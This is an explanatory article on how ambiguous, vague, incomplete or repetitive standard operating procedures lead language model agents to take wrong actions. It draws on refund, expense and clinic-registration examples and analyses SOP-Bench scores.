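# How Ambiguity and Implicit Knowledge in Human-Written Instructions Cause Language Model Agents to Fail

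## Agents, written procedures and what an instruction can leave out

A language model agent is a computer system that uses a large language model, a program trained on text to produce text, to carry out a task over several steps by calling tools and reading their results. Typical jobs include approving refunds and processing insurance claims. Organisations often give an agent the same procedure that their staff follow, which was written for people. The procedure may contain a vague step, a phrase with two meanings, or a step repeated for no stated reason. It may also omit a rule because everyone in the office knows it. An employee usually copes by remembering how a colleague did the job or by asking. An agent that has only the text may take an action the author never intended.

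### How an agent turns a document into actions

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* divides an agent into a model, tools and instructions. Tools are functions in other software, such as looking up an order or sending an email. The instructions are text that contains the company's procedure.

The model only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never runs anything on its own. It writes a structured request, ordinary code carries out the request, and the result is added to the conversation, where the model reads it and continues.

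Suppose a customer writes that she has sent back the lamp from order 5512 and wants her money back. The model reads the procedure and her message and chooses the step "look up the order". It picks the order-lookup tool and enters 5512 as the parameter. The tool returns a record showing one lamp, $60, delivered on 1 March. The model then has to interpret the record and work out the next step. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, point out that a model with the whole procedure in its prompt has to do all of this again on every run. The wording of the procedure can cause errors at any of these stages. For example, the model has to choose a tool if a step doesn't name one, and decide what counts as a good enough result if a step gives no threshold.

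The harness is the software around the model. It assembles the model's context (the text the model sees), runs its tool calls and controls when the model stops. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines the term in much the same way. Stopping rules can be as crude as an error or a maximum number of turns, which OpenAI's guide lists among the common ones. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) also counts limits and verification among the necessary parts, so a harness may block an action the model requests.

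Two agents with the same model and the same procedure can therefore behave differently if their harnesses differ. A harness may lack a tool for asking a supervisor questions, or it may shorten a long document to save space and lose a rule. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) notes that changing the harness can improve an agent's performance while the model stays the same, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats any test of an agent as a test of the model and harness together. So a single failure on a badly written document does not show that the wording was at fault. Showing that requires a comparison in which only the wording changes.

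### Why organisations reuse procedures written for staff

A standard operating procedure (SOP) is a document that tells staff how to carry out a recurring task. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets standards for drug trials, gives the purpose of an SOP as "uniformity of the performance of a specific activity" in its *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice*. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guidance for Preparing Standard Operating Procedures* (EPA, 2001), SOPs keep work consistent when staff change and are also used to train staff and as checklists for inspectors.

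Under the EPA guidance, a reader with limited experience of a procedure but "with a basic understanding" should be able to carry it out unsupervised. The writer may therefore leave out whatever that basic understanding covers. This is sensible for human staff, because the writer lists the training the job requires and a manager assigns someone who has it. A language model has broad general knowledge but no training in the particular office that uses the procedure.

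Nakayama, Sota and colleagues (2026), in *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents*, argue that organisations keep standard operating procedures (SOPs) short so that people can read and maintain them, and that SOPs therefore omit what experienced staff know and what software needs. In their example, an expense procedure requires a manager's approval but omits where to find the manager's ID and which system takes the request.

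Organisations could write a conventional program instead, but someone must then translate the procedure into formal rules by hand. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026) describes this work as labour-intensive and the resulting systems as brittle. OpenAI recommends agents for jobs that have been hard to automate this way: those with many exceptions (its example is refund approval), those whose rules have become too tangled to maintain, and those that depend on free text. For other work, it says, a deterministic program may be enough.

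OpenAI also advises developers to start from existing operating procedures, support scripts and policy documents, then break dense documents into smaller steps, tie each step to a definite action and cover unusual cases. If an organisation pastes in the old document without these changes, the model has to work out the steps, actions and unusual cases itself while doing the task.

Before a programmer can code an instruction such as "verify the return", somebody has to decide what verifying means, so the gap is found early. That check is lost when a model is given the instruction as written. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), which describes putting standard operating procedures (SOPs) in prompts as a way of programming machines in natural language, reports that agents usually fell back on common sense in situations the SOP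 did not cover, which made them flexible but not always accurate.

### One refund procedure, altered five ways

An invented procedure for a small online shop can show what kinds of gap there are. Its complete form reads:

1. Look up the order number in the order system.
2. Look up the order number in the returns log.
3. Approve the refund if the log lists the item as "received" and the customer asked for the refund no more than 30 days after delivery. Otherwise refuse it.
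4. If the item cost more than $100, get the shift supervisor's permission before paying an approved refund.
5. Pay an approved refund to the card the customer paid with. Pay the price of the item, without the delivery charge.
6. Email the decision to the customer.

**Ambiguity.** An instruction is ambiguous if its wording supports two or more reasonable readings. Suppose step 5 reads "pay back the full amount", and the customer paid $60 for the lamp and $8 for delivery. The full amount could be $60 or $68. Thresholds often cause ambiguity. In Nakayama and colleagues' example, an expense procedure covers purchases under $250 and excludes those over $250, so it is unclear whether it covers a purchase of exactly $250.

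**Vagueness.** A vague step names an action but not the method, threshold or standard for it. Steps 2 and 3 would become vague if they were replaced with "verify the return". An employee might check the log, ring the warehouse, ask for a postal receipt or compare serial numbers, and might reasonably stop after any of these. Adding one word would fix "full amount", but "verify the return" doesn't have two distinct readings to choose between, so the author would have to write the missing rule.

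**Missing information.** Missing information is a requirement that the author intended but that appears nowhere in what the agent receives, including the procedure, the customer's request, the tool descriptions and the results the tools return. If the procedure omits step 4, the agent will refund $400 for a coffee machine without asking anyone. But if the payment tool rejects sums above $100 with a note about the supervisor, the agent still has the rule. Omissions are hard to spot because every remaining step is clear.

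**Implicit knowledge.** Implicit knowledge is what a document leaves out because its readers are expected to know it already. Some of it is general, such as the fact that a refund goes to the person who paid even when somebody else writes in, and a model may well have learned this in training. The rest consists of the unstated conventions of a trade or organisation. Suppose step 3 reads "approve the refund if the log shows R2". Everyone in the shop knows that R1 means the parcel has arrived and R2 means that someone has opened it and found the item undamaged, but no text outside the shop explains R2.

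Implicit knowledge and missing information often coincide. The supervisor rule may be absent because its author thought everybody knew it or because the author forgot it. The reason makes no difference to the agent, but it matters to whoever repairs the document, because staff can supply a convention they all know, while a forgotten rule may need a new decision.

**Redundancy.** The last example adds a second "look up the order number in the returns log" after step 4. A redundant step repeats or overlaps another without making clear whether or why someone must do it again. The second lookup may matter because the supervisor takes hours to answer and the warehouse could discover damage in the meantime. Or somebody may have merged two old documents without removing the duplicate. An agent that skips the step is wrong in the first case and right in the second. Repeating a lookup does little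 harm, but repeating a payment costs the shop $60. The EPA guidance tells writers to avoid redundant text but doesn't discuss what a reader should do about it.

An instruction is underspecified when something ambiguous, vague or missing in it leaves unclear which action its author intended. A repeated step can also be underspecified if the instruction doesn't give the reason for the repetition. An agent that notices such a gap can send a clarification request, which is a question to a person about missing or unclear task information or permission. For example, it could ask, "Does the full amount include delivery?" Rereading the log to make sure is not a clarification request, because no person receives a question.

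### Goal, context and constraints

Gaps also differ in whether they affect the task's goal, context or constraints. The goal is the result the author wants, including what counts as finished. The context is the information needed to reach that result, such as which order, records and system are involved. The constraints are limits on how the agent may do the task, such as required approvals and data it must leave alone. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this division to build a test of agents on incomplete tasks. A text can leave any of the three open, as these variants of the refund task show.

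| Part | Complete | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Pay back the price of the item if the customer qualifies, and email the decision | "Compensate the customer if she qualifies" (a refund, a voucher or a new lamp) | "Deal with order 5512" |
| Context | Check the returns log | "Check the log" (the shop also keeps a delivery log) | No mention of a log |
| Constraints | Get permission if the item cost more than $100 | "Get permission above $100" (the item or the whole order) | No mention of permission |

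The division is based on the role a piece of information plays, wherever it appears, so a tool description can supply context that the procedure lacks. The division also helps predict which mistakes people will notice. A customer will complain about receiving a voucher instead of money, but not about receiving $400 without the supervisor's permission, and the shop's records will show the unapproved payment as a finished job.

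### When the instruction was clear

Agents also fail on instructions that leave nothing open. For example, an agent with the complete six steps might approve a refund requested on 3 April for a parcel delivered on 1 March, 33 days earlier. It might also read step 4 and still pay $140 without contacting the supervisor. In both cases the agent has every fact and rule it needs, so the error is an explicit-instruction failure, a failure to do what an instruction states clearly and completely.

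One way to tell the two kinds of failure apart is to ask whether a careful reader with exactly the same material as the agent could have worked out the right action. Anthropic's guide to agent tests proposes a related standard for a good test task, which is that two domain experts, working independently, should reach the same verdict on whether the agent passed. Agreement between experts is not quite enough here, because it can rest on knowledge the agent never received, as it would if two employees of the shop judged R2. The guide also requires that everything the grader checks be clear from the task description, which rules out such cases. In its example, a task asks for a script without specifying a file path, but the grader looks for the script at one particular path, so an agent can fail through no fault of its own.

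Real failures can have more than one cause. An agent that pays $148 for a $140 item without permission has misread "full amount" and ignored step 4, so rewording step 5 would fix only the misreading.

### Two ways to count successes

Nandi and colleagues compute the task success rate as the number of correctly completed tasks divided by the total number of tasks. The rate does not depend on how the agent arrived at its answer, so a lucky guess counts as a success.

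Schabert and Peters therefore also report a grounded success rate: the share of all tasks with a correct result in which the agent also called at least half of the tools the procedure required. Take 100 refund requests, none for an item above $100. An approved refund requires four tools (order lookup, returns lookup, payment and email) and a refusal requires three, so two different tools are enough to reach half in either case. Suppose the agent gets 80 requests right. In 72 of them it called at least two of the required tools. In the other 8 it emailed a refusal without looking anything up, because the customers had mentioned that they bought the item last year. Then:

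- task success rate = 80 / 100 = 80%
- grounded success rate = 72 / 100 = 72%

The remaining 8 are correct but ungrounded. They make up 8% of all tasks and 10% of the correct answers, so a reader comparing published figures has to check which of the two shares each figure is.

A grounded success is still weak evidence that the agent followed the procedure. The measure is based only on which tools the agent called, not on their order, their parameters or whether the agent used the results. In the refund test, an agent that pays and sends the email without consulting either record has called two of the four tools, so the run counts as grounded if the customer was entitled to the money. A stricter threshold would catch this, but Schabert and Peters chose half because many procedures branch, and a correct run through one branch may not need the tools in another.

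## How vague, incomplete and repetitive steps are misread

A success rate measures only how often an agent fails, so finding the sentence in the procedure that caused a failure requires tracing a step from its wording to the tool call it produces. Most of the steps that cause trouble come from competent people writing for colleagues, and knowing why they leave things out helps predict where the gaps will be.

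### Why competent authors leave things out

Some knowledge is hard to write down. Polanyi starts *The Tacit Dimension* from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". The article *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* explains that this tacit knowledge includes hunches and informed guesses, which people cannot always state as propositions. For example, an experienced receptionist may sense that a patient's insurance card is out of date without being able to list the signs.

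Staff could easily write down much of what procedures omit, so it is not tacit in this strict sense. Nakayama and colleagues use the term for such things as whether a $250 limit includes $250 itself, which anyone in the accounts office could explain. Staff can supply such a rule when someone revises the document, but work that depends on a skill they cannot describe may have to stay with a person.

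The philosopher Grice's account of conversation helps explain why an author would leave out something easy to write. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he argued that people in conversation normally expect each other to cooperate, and he broke this expectation down into maxims. Two concern quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more. Another is "Be relevant". He compared conversation to mending a car with a helper. If he needs four screws, he expects the helper to hand him four, not two or six.

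How much detail an instruction needs depends on the reader. "Verify the insurance" is enough for trained receptionists but too little for anyone else. The same sentence can therefore follow Grice's maxim of quantity for one audience and break it for another. An organisation that gives an agent an old procedure is using the same text for a new audience.

Readers also draw conclusions from what an author chose to mention. Grice called this kind of suggestion an implicature. In his example, a man says that a friend with a new job at a bank "hasn't been to prison yet", and the listener wonders why he mentioned prison. In a procedure, "Expenses above $250 require approval" suggests that smaller expenses don't need it, although the sentence states no rule for them.

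Grice noted that giving too much information can mislead hearers into thinking there is some particular point to the excess. This risk matters when a procedure repeats a step. Grice was unsure about his maxim against giving too much information, though, because a surplus might only waste time. He was also writing about conversation, and acknowledged that his scheme would need widening to cover directing other people's actions, as procedures do.

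In conversation, a listener can ask what the speaker meant. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people share their common ground, and argue that people cannot begin to coordinate on content without a vast amount of it. Checking that the other person has understood takes little effort face to face. Brennan writes in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* that people who communicate by letter or email tend to check understanding in larger chunks. A written procedure is an extreme case, because its author may finish the whole document and never learn how readers interpreted a particular step.

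Software developers face a related problem in requirements engineering, the work of specifying what a program must do before it is built. Ambiguity does the most damage there when nobody notices it. Two programmers may each see a different obvious meaning, so neither asks a question and their parts don't fit together. Nakayama and colleagues have a model check a procedure before turning it into instructions for an agent. The model checks whether the procedure defines what starts it, which inputs it needs, the order of steps and branches, the expected output, and how to handle errors. A checklist like this is good at finding missing information, but it is less likely to catch a word that looks clear and has a special meaning in one office.

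### A vague step: "using preferred methodology"

While building their benchmark, Nandi and colleagues had a language model draft a procedure for registering new patients. When they gave the model no list of the data fields, it wrote that staff should calculate a smoking risk index "using preferred methodology". When they supplied the list, it instead named the three permitted values (Never, Former and Current). The finished procedure also assigns them scores of 0, 1 and 2. No clinic is known to have used the vague phrase, but the example is still useful because it shows the same step before and after repair.

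Suppose an agent has the vague version, which mentions a "preferred methodology" but doesn't identify it. Because the agent was trained on a lot of medical text, it may choose pack-years, a common clinical measure calculated by multiplying packs smoked per day by years of smoking. One patient smoked a pack of 20 a day for 20 years and then quit, which makes 20 pack-years. Another started a year ago and smokes two cigarettes a day, which makes 0.1. The agent rates the former smoker as a far higher risk. Under the finished procedure, the former smoker scores 1 and the current smoker scores 2, so the clinic ranks them the other way round.

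The agent has applied a reasonable method correctly, but its figures are wrong for this clinic. If the next tool accepts any number as a risk score, the agent passes on the wrong figures and no error message appears.

The tool's design can prevent this. Nandi and colleagues' tool for calculating lifestyle risk accepts only Never, Former or Current as a smoking status. If the tool enforces this rule, an agent that sends "20 pack-years" will get an error, and the list of permitted values will give it part of what the procedure left out. But for the method of assessment, the tool's description refers to the protocol "defined in the SOP". If the SOP still contained the vague wording, the agent would find no method in either place. The three values also leave open how to classify somebody who quit smoking a few days ago.

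Repairing one step can leave the next one just as vague. The finished procedure scores alcohol from 0 to 3 and exercise from −1 to 2, then tells staff to compute an "aggregate lifestyle score" without a formula. Adding the three numbers is the natural guess, and the sample patients show how far it would get an agent:

| Patient | Smoking | Alcohol | Exercise | Sum | Listed risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
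| P100002 | Current (2) | Moderate (2) | 1–2 times a week (1) | 5 | Medium |
| P100005 | Former (1) | Occasional (1) | 1–2 times a week (1) | 3 | High |

The patient with the lower sum has the higher risk level, so the level must depend on more than the sum. It probably also reflects past surgery and chronic conditions, which the procedure combines into a "weighted risk factor index" without giving the weights. The benchmark's tools return the results of these calculations, but an agent with only the document would have to guess them.

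### An unstated convention: the $250 limit

Nakayama and colleagues' expense procedure has an unclear $250 limit and two working steps. The employee checks the price against the limit, then asks the purchasing department's manager for approval.

Take a chair that costs exactly $250. An agent has to turn the limit into a test, and the result depends on which half of the rule it uses:

- It asks whether the price is under $250. The answer is no, so it stops and sends the employee to some other process.
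- It asks whether the price is over $250. The answer is no, so it carries on and requests approval.

Both tests fit the wording. Stopping delays the employee if the company meant to include $250, and carrying on sends the purchase through the wrong process if it didn't. Nakayama and colleagues had a model turn the procedure into agent instructions, but the result was still unclear about expenses of exactly $250. The heading covers expenses "Under $250", while the list of constraints forbids only expenses over $250.

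In Nakayama and colleagues' account, a developer then specifies that the threshold is exclusive, but doesn't say which range excludes $250. If "under $250" excludes it, the $250 chair falls outside the procedure. Elsewhere they describe the rule differently, as requiring a manager's approval for expenses above $250. If "above $250" excludes the chair, nobody has to approve it. "This procedure covers purchases of $249.99 or less" would make the boundary clear, but not whether the price includes sales tax, which probably affects more purchases than the exact boundary does.

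The tool that sends the approval request needs a recipient, and the procedure identifies one only as the manager of the purchasing department. The model-generated instructions instead have the agent ask for the name of the employee's "direct approver", which most people would take to mean their own boss. In the developer's corrected version, the agent takes the manager's email address from the employee's profile in the personnel system, which presumably lists the employee's own manager. If the original wording was right, the model changed who approves the purchase, and the developer's correction kept that change.

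The wrong recipient is also hard to notice. The lookup succeeds, a real manager replies "yes", and the company's records show an approved purchase. If the agent had had no address, it would have had to stop or ask somebody, and people would have noticed the gap on the first day.

Gaps of this kind cause errors only in some cases, so Nakayama and colleagues go too far when they write that an agent working from such an incomplete procedure "inevitably fails". The boundary makes no difference for a $40 keyboard, and the agent has everything it needs if a tool returns the purchasing manager's address. A procedure can therefore work for months before a request for a $250 chair causes an error. The example also can't show how often real offices leave such gaps, because a language model wrote the expense-approval procedure in Nakayama and colleagues' tests.

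### A repeated step: two insurance checks

UNT Health Science Center's *Patient Registration & Arrival* is a real policy for the clinics of the University of North Texas. It took effect in 2010, and the university last revised it in 2013. Four of its steps matter here:

- **Step 1:** staff enter the patient's insurance information when they schedule the appointment.
- **Step 4:** staff must verify all insurance coverage. They should do so 3 to 7 days before the appointment, and may do it again at the time of the appointment.
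- **Step 5:** the patient signs in on arrival.
- **Step 6:** staff verify the patient's personal and insurance information and enter it into the record system before "patient check in".

Nandi and colleagues point out that steps 4 and 6 both require an insurance check, that neither explains how to do it, and that the reason for two checks is unclear. Step 4 contains a hint about the reason, since a second check on the day makes sense if coverage can change during the week. But that second check is optional in step 4, while the check in step 6 is compulsory, so a reader has to decide whether they are the same check.

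The missing method is also a substantial gap. Advantage HCS's *Front Desk Training Module*, from another clinic operator, lists a verification tool built into the clinic's software, two websites that each cover many insurers, the insurers' own websites, and the telephone. It names the built-in tool as the usual choice and notes that the insurers' sites often give the most detail. An agent with access to all of these would have to choose one, and "verified" could mean anything from "the policy is active" to "the policy covers this doctor".

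Suppose a patient has an appointment on 3 May. The clinic checks her insurance on 28 April and finds it active, but the coverage ends on 30 April. An agent that reaches step 6 on the day of the appointment could read the step in three ways.

| The agent's reading | What it does on 3 May | Result for this patient | Result if her coverage had not changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 6 duplicates step 4, so skip it | Nothing | Misses the lapse | Saves a lookup |
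| Step 6 repeats step 4 | Looks up her coverage again | Finds the lapse before she sees the doctor | Wastes a lookup or a phone call |
| Step 6 is a different check, on whether the recorded details are right | Asks her to confirm her details | Finds the lapse only if she mentions it or shows a new card | Takes a few minutes and may turn up a new address |

Skipping the check looks efficient and would usually do no harm, but when it goes wrong, the patient may have to pay. Under UNT Health's *Patient Financial Policies*, the clinic treats an account as self-pay if the patient has no insurance or no evidence of it. According to UNT Health's *Patient Billing*, patients can expect a statement of any unpaid balance within about 45 days of the visit. By then, the agent's run would have been recorded for weeks as a completed registration.

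A second lookup does little harm, but step 6 also requires staff to enter the information. An agent that repeats the entry with the data from 28 April could overwrite a correction that somebody made in between.

Grice's remark about surplus information suggests why a reader might prefer the third interpretation. If an author mentions insurance twice, a cooperative reader looks for a reason and may conclude that the two checks are different. If the repetition were only an editing mistake, the agent would have invented a distinction the author didn't intend.

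Training material for the clinics' staff suggests that it was deliberate. UNT Health's *Patient Check-In* teaches front-desk staff to ask for the insurance card when the patient arrives so that they can verify current coverage. The patient then reviews a printed sheet of personal details, and staff enter any changes before selecting "Check-in" in the software. The chapter stresses that staff must confirm that the coverage is active even if the patient visited recently. The arrival check therefore includes both insurance coverage and personal details, so an agent that skips it, or asks only about personal details, has left out part of the job.

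The training chapter also clarifies "check in", a term an outsider would have no reason to question. Most people would take "prior to patient check in" to mean before the patient arrives, so an agent might run step 6 the evening before. For these staff, check-in is an operation in the software that comes after the patient has signed in. On that meaning, step 6 belongs between the signature in step 5 and the click on "Check-in", which is where the chapter puts the insurance check. The chapter fits the policy well, but it is evidence of how staff worked and doesn't prove what the policy's writers intended.

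A third problem in step 4 is that it doesn't cover appointments booked at short notice. If a patient calls on Monday for an appointment on Wednesday, the period of 3 to 7 days beforehand has already passed. A receptionist would check straight away, but an agent that treats the period as a strict condition might skip the check or refuse the booking.

### When an author does mark the repetition

Nandi and colleagues compare the Texas policy with a longer one, St. Luke's University Health Network's *Patient Registration and Ongoing Subject Management* (2014). They present the two as procedures from the same domain, but the St. Luke's document is about clinical trial participants and covers the work from when staff identify a candidate until the trial closes.

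Step 2.8 explicitly requires the research coordinator, or someone acting for the coordinator, to follow each participant through the study and repeat steps 2.2 to 2.7. An agent that followed this literally would send the medical records department a new copy of the same signed consent form each time it repeated step 2.5. It would also repeat step 2.6, which is a finance analyst's job. A coordinator knows which of the six steps apply to a later visit, but step 2.8 doesn't specify them.

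The document also describes much of the work twice, once as a list and once as a table, and the two versions differ on who records completed visits in the payment tracker. In the list it is the coordinator, but in the table it is the finance analyst, except for certain visits that involve no billing procedures. A separate description of staff roles also gives a research associate the job of updating the tracker. An agent that works from the list would enter visits that the analyst also enters. The analyst bills the trial's sponsor and checks the tracker regularly, so a duplicate entry could lead to a duplicate bill unless somebody spots it.

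Other gaps in the document are omissions. Step 2.3 tells the coordinator to contact "all appropriate staff" and refers to a separate procedure, SOP 107, for the contacts. An employee can open SOP 107, but an agent that receives only this document doesn't have the contacts, however well it understands clinical trials.

### Is such text simple for people?

Nandi and colleagues present the Texas steps as instructions that "can be simple for humans but confusing for LLMs". In the first version of their paper, from June 2025, they suggest that people who know the field might find the steps less ambiguous than a model would, and add that in their experience such wording is common. In the 2026 version, they state that their experiments indicate the steps are ambiguous for language models.

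Neither version reports a test of the Texas policy, with people or with agents. The benchmark's patient-registration tasks use a different procedure, and its insurance step lists the actions required: log in to the insurer's website, confirm the coverage status and dates, and record the benefits and copayments. Results on those tasks therefore can't show how an agent would handle "verify" with no further detail.

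Nandi and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo rate the Texas and St. Luke's documents, and experienced reviewers of procedures validated the ratings. The model rated the Texas policy as moderately ambiguous, with a low to moderate need for implicit knowledge, and the St. Luke's document as low in ambiguity, with a high need for implicit knowledge. These ratings assess only the text, and no one measured whether readers took the right action. They are also hard to reconcile with the argument, because if staff find the Texas steps easy because of what they already know, the policy should need a good deal of implicit knowledge.

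In the 2025 version, three experts rated the difficulty of the benchmark's ten procedures, and Nandi and colleagues compared the ratings with two agents' success rates. The correlations were 0.19 and 0.12, neither statistically significant. Nandi and colleagues took this as a sign that procedures people find simple can still be complex for models. But with only ten procedures, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The experts also rated how hard the procedures seemed without carrying them out, so there is no human success rate to compare with the agents'.

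UNT Health's training programme is the closest thing to a human comparison, and it suggests that staff did not work from the policy alone. Its list of training materials, last updated in March 2012, includes chapters on registration, preparing for a patient's arrival and check-in, along with a page of insurance websites and a telephone list for insurers. These materials still did not cover everything staff needed. The check-in chapter leaves deductibles (the part of a bill that the patient pays before the insurance does) to on-the-job training, because they vary by clinic. Each clinic also teaches new staff its own rule for patients who arrive late.

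"Simple for humans" may therefore mean simple for people who have taken the training course. A fairer comparison would vary the reader and the training separately. It would give the policy alone to an agent and to people who have never worked in a clinic, then give both the training manual as well. If the people also skip the second insurance check when they have only the policy, the problem is mainly in the document. If they do the check and the agent does not, the agent lacks something that people have without any training.

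## Tests on procedures written by domain experts

SOP-Bench, the source of the smoking-risk example, tests agents on 13 procedures from 12 business domains, such as aircraft inspection, dangerous-goods classification and fraud detection. It contains 2,411 tasks, each covering one case, such as a patient to register or a package to inspect. Because the agents carry out the procedures, the results show where they fail, but often don't show why they fail.

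### How SOP-Bench's procedures and tools came about

Nandi and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, had experts draft each procedure from real industrial work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, an Anthropic model from 2024, then listed the data fields, revised the procedure to match them, and generated the test cases, the tools' descriptions and their code. Experts checked the output at every stage.

The tools are mock-ups that look up a case in a table and return the result stored there. This makes runs repeatable, but it can hide gaps in the written procedure. For example, an agent can score perfectly on patient intake without having to handle the missing lifestyle-score formula, because a tool supplies the result.

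It is also unclear how much of the text the experts wrote themselves. In a longer version of the paper, Nandi and colleagues print a prompt for having a model write a whole procedure from a title, some context and a list of data fields. The prompt calls for heavy jargon and includes the rule that "all necessary instructions to complete the task must be explicitly mentioned". It also forbids bullet points, yet the patient-intake procedure consists almost entirely of them, so either the model didn't follow the prompt or somebody rewrote the result.

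The prompt asked for complete procedures, so any procedure that met this requirement would have no missing information. Experts and the model then deliberately made the procedures harder by adding redundant details, tangents, ambiguous instructions and near-duplicate tools. Nandi and colleagues single out content flagging and customer service for their ambiguous conditions, which require the agent to infer thresholds and criteria from the wording. Most of the other procedures are probably more complete than an ordinary office document like the Texas registration policy.

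### Scores by procedure

Nandi and colleagues tested two agent designs. In the function-calling design, the model calls tools and reads the results for up to 10 rounds. In the ReAct design, it writes its reasoning before each tool call, has up to 15 rounds, and must call at least one tool before it answers. They ran 11 models with ReAct and eight, all from Anthropic, with function calling.

Claude 4 Opus had the best average task success rate with both designs, at 72.4% with ReAct and 68.2% with function calling. The newer Claude 4.5 Opus reached 68.3% with ReAct. The table lists the procedures from easiest to hardest, based on experts' ratings from 1 to 10. Length is in tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes.

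| Procedure | Experts' rating | Tools | Length | Claude 4 Opus, ReAct | Claude 4 Opus, function calling | Best result by any agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient intake | 4.33 | 6 | 753 | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| Warehouse inspection | 4.67 | 12 | 653 | 65% | 56% | 69% |
| Dangerous goods | 5.00 | 5 | 775 | 83% | 73% | 87% |
| Email intent | 5.33 | 4 | 766 | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Referral abuse v1 | 6.33 | 3 | 1,502 | 97% | 95% | 98% |
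| Aircraft inspection | 6.67 | 7 | 834 | 97% | 45% | 99% |
| Traffic spoofing | 6.83 | 6 | 854 | 60% | 79% | 86% |
| Content flagging | 7.67 | 4 | 850 | 27% | 36% | 60% |
| Know Your Business | 8.33 | 8 | 1,359 | 31% | 43% | 58% |
| Video classification | 8.33 | 25 | 1,249 | 94% | 79% | 95% |
| Referral abuse v2 | 8.67 | 6 | 2,576 | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| Customer service | 9.00 | 10 | 1,457 | 56% | 56% | 79% |
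| Video annotation | 9.67 | 26 | 4,492 | 38% | 37% | 58% |

Several agents registered every patient correctly, but none scored above 58% on Know Your Business, which involves checking a company's registration, licences, owners and any sanctions before deciding whether to approve it. With Claude 4 Opus, both agents marked at least 99% of the tasks in every procedure as complete. Almost all of their failures were therefore wrong answers that they had marked as complete, even though the function-calling agent had instructions to stop if it was unsure how to proceed.

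Nandi and colleagues report only completion and success rates, and suggest that later work should also measure planning and the choice of tools.

The first version of the benchmark, from June 2025, had ten procedures and much lower averages, 27% with function calling and 48% with ReAct. Schabert and Peters say that SOP-Bench's own evaluation used Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2. They must mean the first version, because the 2026 version has 11 models. In the 2026 version, the same model averages 66% with function calling and 65% with ReAct. If Schabert and Peters are right, most of the improvement came from changes to the procedures, tools or agents, so comparing the two versions' averages does not show how much models improved.

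The newest model in the 2026 paper dates from late 2025, and Schabert and Peters ran other models in July and August 2026. DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 61% over 12 procedures as originally worded. On a version of Know Your Business that they rewrote to be more explicit, Kimi K2.5 gave the correct answer in 71 of 90 tasks, or 79%. But in 34 of those 71 tasks it called fewer than half of the required tools, so its grounded success rate was 41%. A company that relied on the 79% figure would approve some businesses without most of the checks.

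Wizwand's leaderboard page, *Instruction-following and procedural reasoning on SOP-Bench*, lists higher results from April 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 100% in two harnesses and 85% in a third, and MiniMax M2.7 scored 90% and 95%. All five scores are multiples of 5, as they would be if the test had only 20 tasks, and a sample that small could easily leave out the hardest procedures.

### Does ambiguity explain the spread?

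If ambiguity caused the low scores, agents should do worse on the procedures that experts found more ambiguous. Three experts rated each procedure on how easy it was to understand, on its ambiguity or need for implicit knowledge, and on the complexity of its reasoning. Nandi and colleagues published only the average across these three criteria, not a separate rating for ambiguity.

A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. The correlations below are calculated here from the published figures and do not appear in the paper. Ranking the 13 procedures by the experts' rating and again by Claude 4 Opus's ReAct score gives each procedure a difference between its two ranks. The squares of these differences add up to 570, so:

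rank correlation ≈ 1 − (6 × 570) / (13 × (13² − 1)) ≈ −0.57

This agent tended to do worse on procedures that experts rated as harder. The correlation is only just significant at the 5% level, which with 13 procedures requires a correlation of about 0.56 in either direction.

The relationship also depends on the agent's design. The same calculation for the function-calling agent, with the same model and documents, gives only −0.33. Much of the difference comes from aircraft inspection, where Claude 4 Opus completed 97% of tasks with ReAct and 45% with function calling. The procedure's wording was the same for both agents, so it can't explain the 52-percentage-point gap.

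Even a stronger correlation could not isolate the effect of ambiguity, because the rating also reflects two other qualities. A clearly worded procedure can get a high rating if its rules are very complicated. The procedures also differ in length, which rises closely with the experts' ratings (a rank correlation of 0.86), and in number of tools, which ranges from 3 to 26. The correlation between rating and success is −0.56 after adjusting for length and −0.50 after adjusting for the number of tools, so neither alone explains it. But 13 procedures are too few to adjust for both at once, let alone for subject matter. Video annotation, for example, is the longest procedure and comes with 20 tools it doesn't need, and removing them raised another model's success rate.

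Referral abuse v2 shows how a procedure can be clear but hard for people to follow. It is designed to catch customers who cheat a referral scheme, for instance by creating fake accounts to collect rewards. The agent counts warning signs, gives some of them double weight, and compares the totals with thresholds to classify the violation. It then judges the severity of the case from factors such as revenue and earlier violations, and chooses one of seven penalties. With 28 steps and 12 decision points, the rules are easy for a person to lose track of, but they leave little to interpret. The experts rated this procedure 8.67, the third-highest rating, yet Claude 4 Opus got 98% of the cases right with function calling and 96% with ReAct.

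Weaker models did much worse on v2 than on the simpler v1. DeepSeek R1 fell from 52.5% to 6%, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 52.5% to 8.5%. If the rules are as explicit as Nandi and colleagues' description suggests, most of these errors are failures to follow explicit instructions. The agent's design also mattered, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 97% on v2 with function calling and 10% with ReAct.

Nandi and colleagues list three tools for v1 and six for v2, and mention 13 extra input fields in v2, although they treat the two versions as a controlled comparison with the same inputs and tools. The drop in the weaker models' scores therefore can't be attributed to the more complicated rules alone.

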